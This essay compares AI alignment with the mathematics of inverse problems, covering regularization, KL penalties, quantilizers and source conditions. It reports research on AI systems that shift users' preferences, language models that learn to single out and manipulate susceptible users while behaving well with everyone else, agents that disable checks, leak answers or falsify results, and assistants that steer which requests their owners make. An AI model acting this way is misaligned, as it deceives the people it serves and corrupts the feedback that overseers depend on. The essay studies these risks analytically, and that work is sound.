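An assistant that learns from its owner's approval may be able to change what she approves of, whereas a scanner can't change a body to match the image it produces. If the assistant does this, the misfit between its behaviour and her feedback falls, even though the behaviour is no better by her original standards.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe in them. He rates the first one −100, but it changes his mind and he rates every later one +100, so ten in a row earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, much as recommender systems maximize clicks, will always convert him if it has more than two steps.

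If the system uses Bob's initial judgement throughout, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a believer at the start, the same rule keeps him a believer, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's judgements should count. Each either rewarded some unwelcome influence or was so cautious that the best policy in many settings was to do nothing.

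We can't tell from the numbers alone which judgement is right. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. Bob's ratings could also describe a child who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing, and many people would then trust the later judgement.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible user. Since the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often the manipulation would work on real people.

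An agent can also bypass the person and interfere with the measurement. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases of agents that disabled checks, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results. If an agent modifies its own software, later versions inherit such changes, which can build up.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe the general case, in which a model influences the world that supplies its data, so the training objective depends on the model's current parameters and changes during training. They leave this case out of their main argument because they consider the theory too preliminary. The convergence theorems for inverse problems don't cover it either, because they assume a fixed target.

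A limit on density ratios still helps if the reference policy rarely manipulates people, because a quantilizer manipulates them at most 1/q times as often. But even rare manipulation can corrupt the feedback that developers use to train the next version.

### What would make human purposes small

Regularization can approach the truth arbitrarily slowly even when a true solution exists, the map is fixed and the solver can't interfere. Clason proves that for an unstable problem, no error level, however low, guarantees a given accuracy for every possible cause. The regularized solution converges to each cause as the error shrinks, but no single rate of convergence holds for all of them.

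The example of finding a curve's slope shows what is missing. There, a ripple δ·sin(kt/δ) could change the slope by any amount k, however small its height δ. The ripple's slope changes at a rate of up to k²/δ. If we know that the true slope never changes faster than some rate ρ, we can rule out any ripple for which k²/δ is greater than ρ, which leaves only those with k ≤ √(δρ). Reducing the noise δ to a hundredth then reduces the largest possible error to a tenth.

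Mathematicians call such an assumption a source condition. It requires the true cause to be smooth, in a sense that depends on the measuring process. In Clason's general version, a condition of strength ν means the worst-case error can shrink no faster than δ^(ν/(ν+1)). The curve example corresponds to ν = 1. With a weak condition of ν = 0.1, cutting the noise to a hundredth of its original level reduces the error by only about a third. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes source conditions as central to such results for nonlinear problems too.

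A source condition for human purposes would have to connect what people want with what they say and do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring short programs doesn't provide this connection. We could assume instead that each person wants roughly what most people want. That suits routine tasks, but we can't use it to work out how many corrections an assistant needs before it understands an unusual owner.

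Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more promising candidate, resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, the owner's decision to restore the files on Monday is stronger evidence of what she wants than her hurried deletions on Friday, if she thought longer about restoring them. The assumption also counts against the theory that she wants the opposite of what she appears to want and reliably fails to get it, because that would be a very poor use of her time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this assumption may avoid the ambiguity, and they offer no theorem about how quickly an assistant would learn.

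A penalty on behaviour can only help if distance from the reference policy is related to error in the proxy. Wahi shows that the two may be unrelated. In his example, a system can produce three outputs, all worth 0, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. The reference policy produces each a third of the time. A policy that produces the overrated output 15% of the time and one of the others 70% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference. Another policy stays closer to the reference, with a divergence of only 0.013, but exploits the error more, producing the overrated output 40% of the time.

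Distance from the reference does limit how much worse the exploitation can get. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving away from the reference changes the average error by at most M·√(KL/2). With M = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. A divergence of 2 allows a change of up to 1, which is already the most the range permits.

### Several good answers

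Only one reconstruction of a scanned body can be right, but several ways of sorting a folder can be. If sorting by date and sorting by project tie for the best score, the tie is harmless, and it usually does little harm if a small change in the wording makes the assistant switch between them. A tie between sorting everything and deleting everything is dangerous. Both ties violate Hadamard's uniqueness condition, but the folder's owner needs only that every solution be acceptable to her.

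Carroll and colleagues find some hope in this, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count. Spizzirri objects that a system must eventually choose one option. He argues that a principled rule for choosing brings back a ranking of values, while an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to follow human values. That last point seems too strict when every remaining option is acceptable, because picking one at random doesn't imply that it is the best. Determining which options are acceptable is harder, since a threshold on a faulty proxy also lets bad ones through.

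Completing the ranking can create a new danger by giving an assistant a reason to influence which requests it gets. Suppose an assistant scores each kind of request separately and adds up its scores over time. If easy requests score 10 and hard ones score 6, it gains 4 whenever it persuades the owner to ask for something easy instead of something hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose leaving outcomes under different requests unranked, so that the assistant does its best on each request but has no reason to influence which ones it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale. A penalty or prior that supplied one complete ranking would rank the outcomes that their proposal needs to leave unranked.

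### Training penalties and learned goals

Minimizing Tikhonov's expression gives the solver its answer, whereas training a model with a penalty gives developers a system that will then act in situations the training didn't cover. Maier and colleagues point out that, even if the objective is right, far more functions fit a finite set of training data than perform as well as possible everywhere. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler functions, which often helps, but a model that learns to recognize insects from photographs may still rely on the leaves in the background.

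A KL penalty can't distinguish two goals that produce the same behaviour in training, because it depends only on that behaviour. Both goals lead to the same reward and the same penalty for every β. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. If the robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, it cleans well and gets a good training score. Once it learns that cleaning only moves the dirt, it has no reason to continue.

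This objection is weaker against methods that limit each action while the system is in use. A quantilizer with a reliable reference policy still limits density ratios in new situations, however the scores were produced. But if the reference policy is a trained model, the same question arises about what that model learned.

### Explanation or new names

A sceptic can point out that AI researchers obtained most of these results without the comparison. Proving the quantilizer's bound takes one multiplication and a sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive their theorem from competition for limited resources and offer it as a justification for avoiding impact. Liu and colleagues found a penalty weight that closely resembles Tikhonov's α, but they don't mention Tikhonov. Resemblances between methods that add a term to an objective are easy to find, especially once the results are known.

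The theory of inverse problems can also mislead people into expecting every faulty proxy to cause harm eventually, insisting on a unique answer when several would be acceptable, or trusting feedback that the system itself has changed.

One part of the comparison is literally true. Inferring rewards from noisy choices is a linear inverse problem when the noise level is known, so the results on minimum-norm solutions apply directly.

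The reasoning behind the Bakushinskii veto also carries over in a simple form. Suppose two owners state the same objective, and it is exactly right for one and badly wrong for the other. A rule that depends only on the objective gives both the same β, so the penalty will be too strong for the first owner or too weak for the second. This conclusion doesn't require any theory of inverse problems, but the theory gives us a useful reason to ask what a method assumes about errors when it seems to need no estimate of them.

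The comparison would be more convincing if it predicted a result we didn't already know. If training acts as a prior, the strength of a model's default should determine how much evidence it takes to overturn it. Suppose a model chooses numbers over text for its identifiers 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and each example of text in the existing code triples the odds of text. Three examples should then make text the more likely choice, since 3³ = 27. A default of 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, should take seven examples, since 3⁶ = 729 and 3⁷ = 2,187. These numbers don't follow from the general claim that models have habits and respond to examples.

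The experiment by Zhu and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this prediction, because moving an example to another file could reverse an agent's choice. The prediction could still hold if examples in some files count for more than examples in others. To test that, researchers would have to estimate how much weight each file carries on one set of tasks and use those weights to predict choices on another, because weights fitted after seeing the choices could explain almost any result.
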